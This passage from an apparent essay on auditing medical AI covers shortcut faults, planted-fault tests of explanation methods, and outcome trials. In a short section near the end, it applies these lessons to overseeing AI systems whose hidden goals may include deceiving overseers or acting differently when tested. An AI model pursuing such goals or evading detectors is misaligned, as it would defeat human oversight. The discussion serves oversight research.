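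The rule accurately predicted deaths under existing care. But the model was meant to help decide who should get that care, and the rule would have led it to recommend withholding the treatment that was saving asthmatic patients. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because the predictions would have stayed accurate as long as hospitals kept treating these patients aggressively.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned that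 asthma was protective, but as a single weight that anyone could find and change.

In this case, the researchers found a misleading pattern in the data by reading an interpretable model. They inferred that the black-box model must have learned the same pattern, but nobody explained the black box itself.

### Reading and editing an additive model

The project gave up some accuracy in order to have a model it could read. Caruana and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with a generalised additive model that also includes pairs of features:

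$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $x_j$ is the patient's value for feature $j$. Each $f_j$ is a curve that converts one feature into risk points. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features and can be drawn as a coloured grid. The function $g$ turns a probability $p$ into log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that the contributions can be added. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

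The researchers fitted this model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. It had 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs of features, so an expert could inspect the whole model in 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model kept most of that advantage.

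The age curve, for example, is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero around 70, and reaches +0.35 at 86. Suppose the baseline risk of death is 10%, which is −2.20 in log odds, and a patient's other features contribute nothing. The total is then −2.47 at age 40, a 7.8% risk, and −1.85 at age 86, a 13.6% risk. The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86. The paper suggests that the first may come from changes in activity or insurance at retirement, and the second from doctors treating patients over 85 differently, though the second could also be an artefact of the model.

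The graph for asthma has only two values, and "yes" lies below "no". An expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average prediction unchanged. The correct value for asthma cannot be estimated from the data, because most of the asthmatic patients in it received intensive care, so someone with medical knowledge has to choose the value. Leaving asthma out and retraining could be worse, because the curves for related features would shift. Some of asthma's apparent benefit might then move to wheezing, which is also in the dataset.

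The graphs also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. The 1990s researchers had not noticed either pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before changing the model's terms. They warned readers not to interpret the graphs as causal.

Reading every graph becomes impractical as models grow. The paper's other model, which predicted hospital readmission within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Six terms only partly explain a prediction, and a fault like the asthma rule could remain in a graph that nobody reads.

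### Searching for suspicious shapes

A computer can do some of this reading if someone specifies what a fault looks like. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues reasoned in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) that a patient's untreated risk should change smoothly as a blood test gets worse. If the curve jumps, or if risk falls among the sickest patients, doctors have probably started a treatment at that point.

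The team wrote one statistical test for jumps and another for reversals. The first compares how well the data fit the stepped curve with how well they fit a version whose step is smoothed into a slope. The second looks for places where a rising curve starts to fall. The team applied the method to the old pneumonia data and to three sets of intensive-care records that one US hospital collected over three decades.

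In the pneumonia data, a history of asthma still appeared to lower the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and chest pain by more than 30%. The intensive-care records contained similar patterns. The risk of death rose as blood sodium climbed above 145 milliequivalents per litre, the top of the healthy range, but began to fall at 150. Patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. In the newest records, risk was highest at moderately raised levels (3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre) of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

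Treatment records supported the suspected cause. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes once sodium passed 150, and their use of continuous dialysis rose sharply once creatinine passed 3 and again once it passed 6. Lengerich and colleagues see this partly as a chance to improve care, since patients just below a threshold might benefit from the treatment that patients above it already get. They acknowledge that proving this would require prospective studies, and that some jumps may appear because few patients had values in that range.

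The researchers needed only a general idea of how treatment distorts a risk curve. The search then found the affected features, so they did not have to guess in advance that sodium was a problem. The search would miss a fault that leaves the curve smooth.

### Text markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

An X-ray has no named features to graph, so researchers have to work out what a network is using. In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected a problem with the training data. The teams had taken their positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a network could use any consistent difference between the sources to tell them apart.

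DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of images from scientific papers and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem, and the drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

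This external test showed that something was wrong, but not what it was. The researchers then made heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body. The maps also highlighted arrows, the image's edges and the area around the shoulders.

For a second source of clues, the researchers trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed text markers and altered the borders of the image. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. The generators must therefore have changed most of what the classifiers relied on, but this did not establish which changes mattered.

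To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The positive image's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63. The negative image's rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray raised the log odds by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network used the markers and shoulders, but not how much it used them on average.

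The researchers could have formed the hypothesis without the heat maps, because they also averaged all the images from each source, and the averages showed the differences in markers and borders. But an average of the training images cannot show whether a network uses those differences, so only the swaps could determine that.

### Shortcuts that survive external validation

External validation, which Ghassemi and colleagues preferred to explanations, did reveal that the COVID-19 networks were faulty, but DeGrave and colleagues found that it would miss some shortcuts. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative X-rays in the same way in the original and Spanish data. A network that relied on position would therefore keep some of its accuracy on the Spanish data and appear to be detecting disease.

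A patient's sex could have a similar effect. If men tested positive more often everywhere, a network that recognised male chests would seem to detect COVID-19 everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can identify a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, even in images from hospitals outside their training data. This shows that both shortcuts were available, but not that the COVID-19 networks used them. The shoulder experiment makes the evidence about position stronger. Half of the networks' performance had already disappeared in Spain. The researchers considered that loss together with these shortcuts and concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of disease.

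The asthma rule is another fault that external validation could easily have missed. According to Lengerich and colleagues, the pneumonia data came from 78 hospitals in 23 US states. Data from any new hospital that also sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care would have confirmed the rule.

External validation exposes shortcuts that work in one place but fail in another. A shortcut that works everywhere cannot be detected from the model's accuracy, so somebody has to find out what the model is using. This is the strongest argument from medicine for inspecting models as well as testing them.

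### Known and unknown faults

A known fault, such as a network's reliance on text markers, is one that somebody already suspects and can describe, while an unknown fault is one that nobody has thought of. DeGrave and colleagues had a good idea of what was wrong before they made any heat maps, so their success is little evidence of whether inspecting a model can reveal unknown faults.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied both kinds by planting faults in models. One task was to estimate the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to read the tag instead of the bones. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background. They did the same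 with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They then added the signal to images that lacked it, to check that each network had learned the shortcut. They counted a network as faulty if it switched to the linked category more than 85% of the time, and as clean if such switches happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and category.

The study tested heat maps and two other kinds of explanation. A concept score measures how sensitive a prediction is to an idea that the user defines with example images, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist". Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The researchers compared explanations of faulty and clean networks using three measures:

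- **Known signal detection** uses images that contain the planted signal. It measures how closely the faulty network's explanation matches an ideal one that marks only the signal.
- **Cause for concern** uses images without the signal. It measures how similar the two networks' explanations are, because if they look alike, nothing will alert the auditor.
- **False alarm** uses images with the signal and again compares the two networks. If the explanations look alike, an auditor may wrongly condemn the clean network.

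For heat maps, each measure is a similarity score. The paper treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. On hand X-rays, four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 at detecting a known tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 at detecting a known blur. Their false-alarm scores for the tag were 0.51 to 0.68, so the maps often highlighted the tag even when the network did not use it. Concept scores produced fewer false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes if the user tested for those concepts, but the scores for ordinary anatomical concepts gave no sign of a fault.

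An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may not recognise it as a fault when she sees it highlighted, and she may never look at an image that contains it. Asking for explanations of more images solves the problem of never seeing the tag only if some of those images have it.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend using it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

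| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the explanations tested, only concept scores led people to reject the faulty model, and only after a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective against unknown faults.

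The ratings are a little more favourable. Among people who received no warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the clean model at 4. A reviewer left undecided might at least ask for more tests. Influential training images were less useful, because they made people equally doubtful about both models. The participants were judging models that classified dogs, and about a quarter of them had no familiarity with machine learning, so a team of radiologists and engineers might do better with a medical model.

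### Signals that people cannot see

People may fail to notice a fault even when the explanation contains evidence of it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human auditor with a classifier. For each planted fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

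On one set of images, the classifier identified the faulty networks from heat maps with 72% to 83% accuracy, depending on the fault, compared with 50% for guessing. On another set it scored between 99% and 100%. It succeeded even with images that lacked the planted signal and belonged to unrelated categories, where people could see nothing unusual in the heat maps.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the earlier measures. In their tests, heat maps made entirely of random noise scored 0.965 for known signal detection, while ideal maps scored 1. A high similarity score can therefore be almost meaningless unless researchers compare it with the score for noise.

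This result contradicts the idea that post-hoc explanations carry no information about unknown faults, but it does not show that an auditor could find such a fault. The classifier learned from dozens of networks that the researchers had deliberately given the same fault, and anyone who could build that collection would already know what the fault was. The experiment also used toy images of geometric shapes, and a classifier trained on one kind of fault might not recognise another. The result does suggest that AI auditors, given suitable examples to learn from, could extract more from explanations than people can.

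### Finding and correcting shortcuts in recent models

Shortcuts are still common in medical imaging. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) traces them to scanners, imaging protocols, unbalanced patient groups and hospital routines. Recent work has focused on detecting shortcuts with less prior knowledge and then removing them.

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) look for unusual behaviour inside the network. For each image, their method calculates how much each internal unit contributed to the diagnosis, then groups images for which the network relied on similar units. A small group far from the others may indicate a shortcut. In a network that detects skin cancer, such groups contained images with rulers or with the dark circle that a microscope leaves around the picture. Another group contained images with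 plasters, which appear mostly beside harmless moles in the training data. A network that has learned this association might dismiss a melanoma because it has a plaster next to it.

Once an expert confirms that a group represents a fault, the method finds a corresponding direction in the network's internal activity. If $a(x)$ is the list of activity levels for image $x$ and $h$ is the direction for "ruler", a high score $h^\top a(x)$ means the image probably contains a ruler. The researchers used these scores to find rulers and pacemakers in images that human annotators had failed to label.

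They then changed the networks to depend less on the shortcuts. One technique removes activity along the fault's direction, but only in images that appear to contain the fault. To test it, the researchers added artificial shortcuts to images of every diagnosis, so that the shortcuts no longer predicted the diagnosis. The corrected skin-cancer network was right for 87% of clean images but only 60% of images with an added microscope circle. For images of the gut, accuracy fell only from 97% on clean images to 92% on images with an added timestamp. All the techniques they tried reduced the networks' reliance on the shortcuts, but this one did not eliminate it for skin cancer.

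Looking for unusual behaviour can miss a fault that is common. Pahde and colleagues found that the timestamp did not clearly stand out as an unusual concept because the network relied on it so heavily, and they needed a different grouping method to detect it. Unusual behaviour can also be medically correct but rare, so an expert has to examine each group. And removing a shortcut can damage valid knowledge that the network represents in a similar way, such as a colour pattern that signals disease but resembles normal variation in skin tone.

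*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests models with a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. When the researchers added one disease to healthy X-rays, four existing models also raised their estimates for other diseases. The models seemed to respond partly to general signs of illness. The researchers then trained a model on both real and edited images. Its AUC was 3–19% higher than a comparable model's in internal tests, and it did better on five of six diseases in external tests.

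The editing tool also had faults. For the six diseases the researchers kept, radiologists judged that the requested disease was present in 89–99% of images, but the tool often added an unrequested enlarged heart. Because of these unintended changes, some of the models' "wrong" estimates may have been correct. The retrained model also tended to overlook a disease when another was present, because the researchers had added only one disease to each edited image.

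Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, automated more of the process. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a chest X-ray model's activity into features, searched these automatically for spurious ones, and trained the model not to rely on them. In a test where a shortcut was correlated with the diagnosis, accuracy for the worst-served group of patients reached its ceiling. This is a promising sign that the search may not need an expert to look at every cluster.

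Other work has found signs of a fault without confirming it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies attention heads (components that select which parts of an image to combine) that focus on annotations in chest X-rays. One head did so in 62% of 200 images from one dataset and 79% of 200 from another, and similar heads appeared in three network designs. This is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but a network can attend to an annotation without basing its diagnosis on it. Confirming the shortcut requires changing the annotation or disabling the head and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

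### What the successful audits had in common

The auditors who found real faults had a hypothesis to test, though they got it in different ways. DeGrave and colleagues got theirs from how other teams had assembled their data. The researchers who found the asthma rule needed no prior suspicion, because they could read the rules and see that one was absurd. Lengerich and colleagues specified the shape of a fault, and Pahde and colleagues searched for groups of images that the network handled differently. Inspection can therefore uncover a fault that nobody has thought of, if it covers enough of the model and presents its findings in a form that people recognise.

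People needed medical knowledge to recognise these faults. Nothing in the pneumonia data marked the asthma rule as a mistake, and Pahde and colleagues still needed experts to tell a shortcut from a rare but valid sign. Relying on experts is a problem when a network uses a cue that no expert would recognise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks exploit cues in medical images that are not obvious to people, and calls for methods to detect them.

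The most convincing audits also included an experiment that could have proved the hypothesis wrong. For example, swapping the text markers might have had no more effect than swapping random patches. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) argues that medical imaging lacks established methods for testing explanations this way, so researchers cannot give good explanations with confidence. The asthma case is an exception, because withholding care from asthmatic patients to see how many died would have been unethical. The researchers relied instead on what they knew about how hospitals treated these patients.

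The clinicians in Jabbour's trial had the medical knowledge but, unlike an audit team, could not change an X-ray and run the model again. The disappointing trials of explanations at the bedside therefore do not show that audits fail. But the published successes do not show how often inspection works either, because researchers write about the faults they find and nobody can count the ones they miss. Measuring that requires planting faults and seeing how many the auditors find. Adebayo and colleagues did this with discouraging results, and auditing games now apply the same design to language models.

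## What happened when a medical model saw what doctors could not?

The faults that successful audits found were easy to recognise once they had been found. A doctor knows that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia and that a text marker is not a sign of COVID-19. A smarter-than-human system might rely on something its overseers would not recognise even while looking straight at it. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a network that can extract information from an image when specialists cannot. Researchers have closely studied two such abilities, predicting race from X-rays and predicting sex from photographs of the retina. They have explained much more about how networks predict sex than about how they predict race.

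### Predicting race from X-rays

Radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using about 680,000 chest X-rays from three US sources. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 (guessing would score 0.5), even when the test images came from a different hospital system. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

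The researchers define race as a social, political and legal category, which makes the result stranger, because something physical in the image must correlate with race. They tested the likely clues. If a clue explained the networks' ability, it should predict race well by itself, and the networks should do badly without it.

| Suspected clue | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone, no image | 0.55 |
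| Disease | Diagnoses alone, no image | 0.52–0.61 |
| Disease | X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| Breast density and age | Both together, no image | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size | All together, no image | 0.64–0.65 |

None of the clues explained how the networks predicted race. Differences between hospitals or machines did not explain it either, because networks trained on images from a single site or type of equipment still predicted race well. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, a figure that the article lists without discussing. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from, but disease could also matter more than the other tests suggest.

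Heat maps didn't show what the networks were using to predict race. They marked no region consistently, and when the researchers covered the regions that were marked, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher, so those regions contained some of the information but a good deal of it was elsewhere. In most cases, networks could predict race from one ninth of the image almost as well as from the whole. They did better than chance on X-rays shrunk to four pixels by four. They also succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

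A heat map is useful only if the evidence is in a particular place. If the evidence is spread over the whole image, a faithful map would be nearly uniform, and a doctor would learn nothing from it. The spread also makes information about race hard to remove, and Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers could make an imaging model "colorblind" by deleting it. They recommend checking how well models perform for each racial group, which doesn't require explaining the models' predictions.

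### Were the networks detecting something else?

Networks might predict race by detecting other things that differ between groups, such as age or illness. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues argued this in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), using more than 500,000 heart ultrasound videos from two Californian health systems. A network trained on videos from one system and tested on videos from the other predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85, but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71.

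The researchers then varied the training data. When the White and non-White groups contained equal shares of men, the AUC for race was 0.57. As they made the White group more male and the non-White group more female, the AUC rose towards 0.84, about what a network achieves when predicting sex. Changing the racial mix had almost no effect on predictions of sex. A simple formula that predicted race from only the patients' other diagnoses reached 0.62, about as good as the video networks trained at the same hospital. Chronic kidney disease, for example, appeared in the records of 41% of Black patients and 25% of White patients.

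This shows that a network will use sex as a stand-in for race if the two are correlated in the data. In the extreme case, every White patient is male and every other patient is female, so the two labels are identical and the network can hardly avoid using sex. But in the hospital's real data, matching the groups by sex lowered the AUC only from 0.59 to 0.57. The ultrasound networks could barely predict race even before matching, so there was little for a confounder to explain.

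In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) trained a network on X-rays from one US medical centre and tested it on X-rays from another, varying the mix of ages and sexes in the test set. The AUC for predicting race was about 0.93 with the most favourable mix. With the least favourable, it was about 0.87 when they varied sex and 0.85 when they varied age. They conclude that confounders may be the main reason networks can predict race, but their results suggest that age and sex, at least, are not, because the network kept most of its ability even with the least favourable mix.

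The objection is harder to dismiss in a more elaborate form, in which many weak clues might together reveal race. For example, a hospital record may list heart failure only as present or absent, while a network can detect how severe it is and how long the patient has had it. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible, and they could rule out only the clues they had thought of and could measure.

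A network built for diagnosis may contain information about a patient's race without relying on it. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the X-ray study, also reports predicting race, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90, from a network trained only to recognise when two X-rays belonged to the same person. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports similar results for networks trained to rate breast density. Race predictors built on those networks reached about 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a network trained to predict race. Racial variation in the density network's training data made no difference, which suggests that general-purpose image features contain information about race.

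A diagnostic network that can detect a patient's race may use it to predict disease. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) warns that if race is easier to extract from an image than disease is, a network will very probably learn it as a shortcut, as the COVID-19 networks did with text markers. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a chest X-ray model that contained far more information about race than radiologists could get from the images. The model missed disease more often in Black women and other groups, and its disparities were larger than the radiologists'. This fits the shortcut theory but doesn't prove that the information about race caused the disparities. To test that, someone would have to change the apparent race of an X-ray and see whether the diagnosis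 changed, but nobody knows what in the image to change.

### Learning to tell a man's retina from a woman's

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known that the sexes differed there. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the figure. Other teams later came close. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that reached an AUC of 0.93 but was right for only 78.6% of 252 photographs from another clinic.

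Poplin's team made heat maps, which highlighted the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) in 78% of the images they examined and the blood vessels in 71%. As usual with heat maps, these showed ophthalmologists where to look but didn't identify which features mattered there.

Some researchers measured eyes directly instead of studying the network. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, describe a formula that estimates sex from 42 measurements, such as the angles of the vessels and the colour around the disc. In their group's studies, formulas of this type identified sex correctly in 77.9% of people in their twenties, 80.4% of people over 40 and 63.2% of children aged about eight. Among other differences, women's vessels ran closer to the centre of vision. But clinicians had chosen what to measure,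 so the network may have been using something else.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues started from the network instead. They treated its explanations as ideas to test rather than as answers, and worked in four phases, with separate images for each round of testing.

1. **Training.** They trained a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, leaving out diseased ones in case some diseases were commoner in one sex. Its AUC was 0.66 on one set of new images and 0.73 on another. This is far below 0.97, but Poplin's team had about 540 times as many images.
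2. **Inspiration.** They made heat maps, and they also used software that alters a photograph until the network scores it as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like vessels and a sharper optic disc. From this the team wrote down 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches.
3. **Exploration.** They measured all 14 features in 100 photographs that the network had never processed. Nine differed between the sexes in the expected direction.
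4. **Verification.** They measured those nine again in 400 more photographs, with a correction for running several tests at once. Five held up. Men's vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

The last phase changed the conclusions a good deal. In the first 100 photographs, men's optic discs were larger than women's by 0.71 standard deviations, one of the clearest differences in the study. In the next 400, the gap was 0.12 and no longer significant. Even the differences that remained significant were smaller, with the difference in the number of branches falling from 1.07 standard deviations to 0.27.

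The team then tested whether people could use the features it had found. Twenty-six ophthalmologists looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each with one male and one female eye, and picked the male one. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they scored 65.9%. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal images went from 52.0% to 66.2%. Years of examining eyes gave the specialists no advantage, so finding the features seems to have been harder than learning to use them.

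These scores can be compared directly with an AUC, since both measure how often the right member of a random pair is picked. People did about as well as the network they learned from, but far worse than the best networks, whose AUC of 0.97 would mean 97 correct choices in 100 pairs. The ophthalmologists scored 16 points above the 50% expected from guessing, about a third of the strongest known network's 47-point margin, though the two were tested on different images.

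The evidence has two gaps. The practice pairs may have taught people something besides the five features, since feedback alone can improve performance on a visual task. The researchers also never tested whether the network relied on those features, for example by adding vessel branches to a photograph and checking whether its score changed. They used the network to discover something true about eyes, which is enough for science. *An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes applications* (National University of Singapore, 2026) describes a perspective article that proposes a general method of this type for turning patterns found by AI into testable hypotheses. But an overseer needs to know something true about the network itself, which is a different and stricter requirement.

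### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

The retina network was better than doctors at one odd task that no doctor had ever practised. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is better than every human at a game people have studied for centuries. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract chess ideas from AlphaZero that the best players did not already have.

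They looked for concepts represented as directions in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the activity in contrasting cases, such as the line of play AlphaZero preferred and a line it considered and rejected, and solved for a direction that separated the two. This method produces far more candidates than anyone could study. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of the work, compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

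The researchers therefore filtered the candidate concepts before any person saw them. They kept a concept only if another network learned to play example positions better after being shown them. This test alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also discarded concepts that already appeared in ordinary human games.

Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. With so few players and no comparison group, part of the gain could be due to practice or to easier positions in the final round. The grandmasters learned from examples, without anyone having to put the concepts into words.

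Orgad and colleagues list this study among the interpretability work with the most concrete and best-tested results, though they also call translating internal signals into meaningful concepts a critical bottleneck for the field. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects the study to the alignment problem of eliciting a superhuman system's knowledge.

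The discarded 97.6% of directions deserve as much attention as the grandmasters' scores. A discarded direction may have been meaningless, or it may have been a real part of AlphaZero's skill that the method could not pass on, and the filter can't distinguish the two. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. The researchers searched a different grandmaster-level chess network for familiar ideas, such as control of the centre. They could detect these with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which account for the network's superior play. The deeper layers may represent the same ideas in a form the researchers' method could not detect, or they may use different ideas.

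The grandmasters' score also measured how often they found AlphaZero's move. That is a sensible target in chess, because AlphaZero's training rewarded only winning and further analysis can confirm that a move is strong. Learning to agree with a system would not protect anyone if its aims were in doubt.

### Would the same approach work for goals and plans?

Delavari's team could check every hypothesis because each photograph came with the patient's recorded sex. Similarly, researchers discovered networks' ability to identify race only because hospitals had recorded patients' race and somebody thought to train a network to predict it. No comparable record exists of an AI's goals. Developers know which goal they rewarded, but an AI can learn a different one, as did the agent that learned to collect keys after being rewarded for opening boxes. Plans are easier to check, because a researcher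 who has decoded a plan for the next few moves can wait and see whether the AI makes them. This helps less when the plan's important step comes much later, or only in circumstances that rarely arise.

A goal such as "stop the overseers from finding out" is easy to put into words, whereas nobody has managed to say what in an X-ray reveals race. An overseer might also be able to detect such a goal without understanding the internal signal that reveals it. The networks that identify race from X-rays show that, with enough labelled examples, a machine can learn to detect something that people cannot see or explain. Researchers could in principle train a similar detector on an AI's internal activity, using examples of honest and deceptive behaviour.

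The ultrasound study shows how that could go wrong. If the deceptive examples were all about, say, money, the detector might learn to recognise talk of money, and it would pass every test built from similar examples. Researchers can balance the data for the confounders they have thought of, as Duffy and colleagues did with sex, but for the others they would need new cases with known answers.

People who have studied an AI's goals can also be tested, much as the ophthalmologists were. A natural test is to have them predict what the system will do in situations they haven't seen, and compare their predictions with those of people who never saw the explanations. This is feasible for everyday behaviour but least feasible for the situations that matter most, which may be too dangerous to stage. A system that can tell it is being tested might also behave differently in a staged version. Without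 such tests, an overseer would be unable to tell which of several promising ideas were wrong, as Delavari's team was before the last 400 photographs.

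## Can outcomes replace explanations when humans cannot check the answers?

Delavari's team used recorded answers to discard its wrong ideas about the retina, and medicine relies on such answers far more widely. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody can fully explain, because patients who take them do better than patients who don't. A hospital could treat an AI the same way, ignoring how it works and tracking what happens to patients. If this were always possible, the disappointing record of explanations would hardly matter.

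### How medicine tests what it cannot explain

A randomised trial assigns patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so a large difference in how the two groups fare probably comes from the treatment. Researchers can test an AI this way too. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, included about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, an AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, and most were read by only one radiologist.

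The main measure was how many cancers were diagnosed between screenings, since the readers may have missed some of those. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. Screening with the AI was no worse by the trial's criterion and took 44% fewer readings, and the trial could establish this without anyone knowing how the network recognised a tumour.

External validation is cheaper than a trial because it needs only existing records from another site. Monitoring after release is meant to detect harms that are too rare to show up in a trial, or that begin after a change, such as when a hospital changes its scanner.

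In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends this approach against people who want a medical AI not only to be accurate but also to justify each recommendation from causal knowledge of the disease. London replies that medicine itself often cannot meet that standard. As *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts, he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and that researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. A doctor's own judgement can also be opaque to everyone else. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, London also argues that some therapies had a causal rationale that later turned out to be wrong. He concludes that careful testing is often a better guide than theory.

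### A convincing mechanism that cost lives

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a good example of London's point. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. An extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm. Some drugs suppress extra beats, so it seemed obvious that they would save lives, and doctors prescribed them widely.

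The researchers first gave each patient a drug, and only patients whose extra beats it suppressed entered the main trial. They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After an average of ten months, the deaths were as follows.

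| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **63 (8.3%)** | **26 (3.5%)** |

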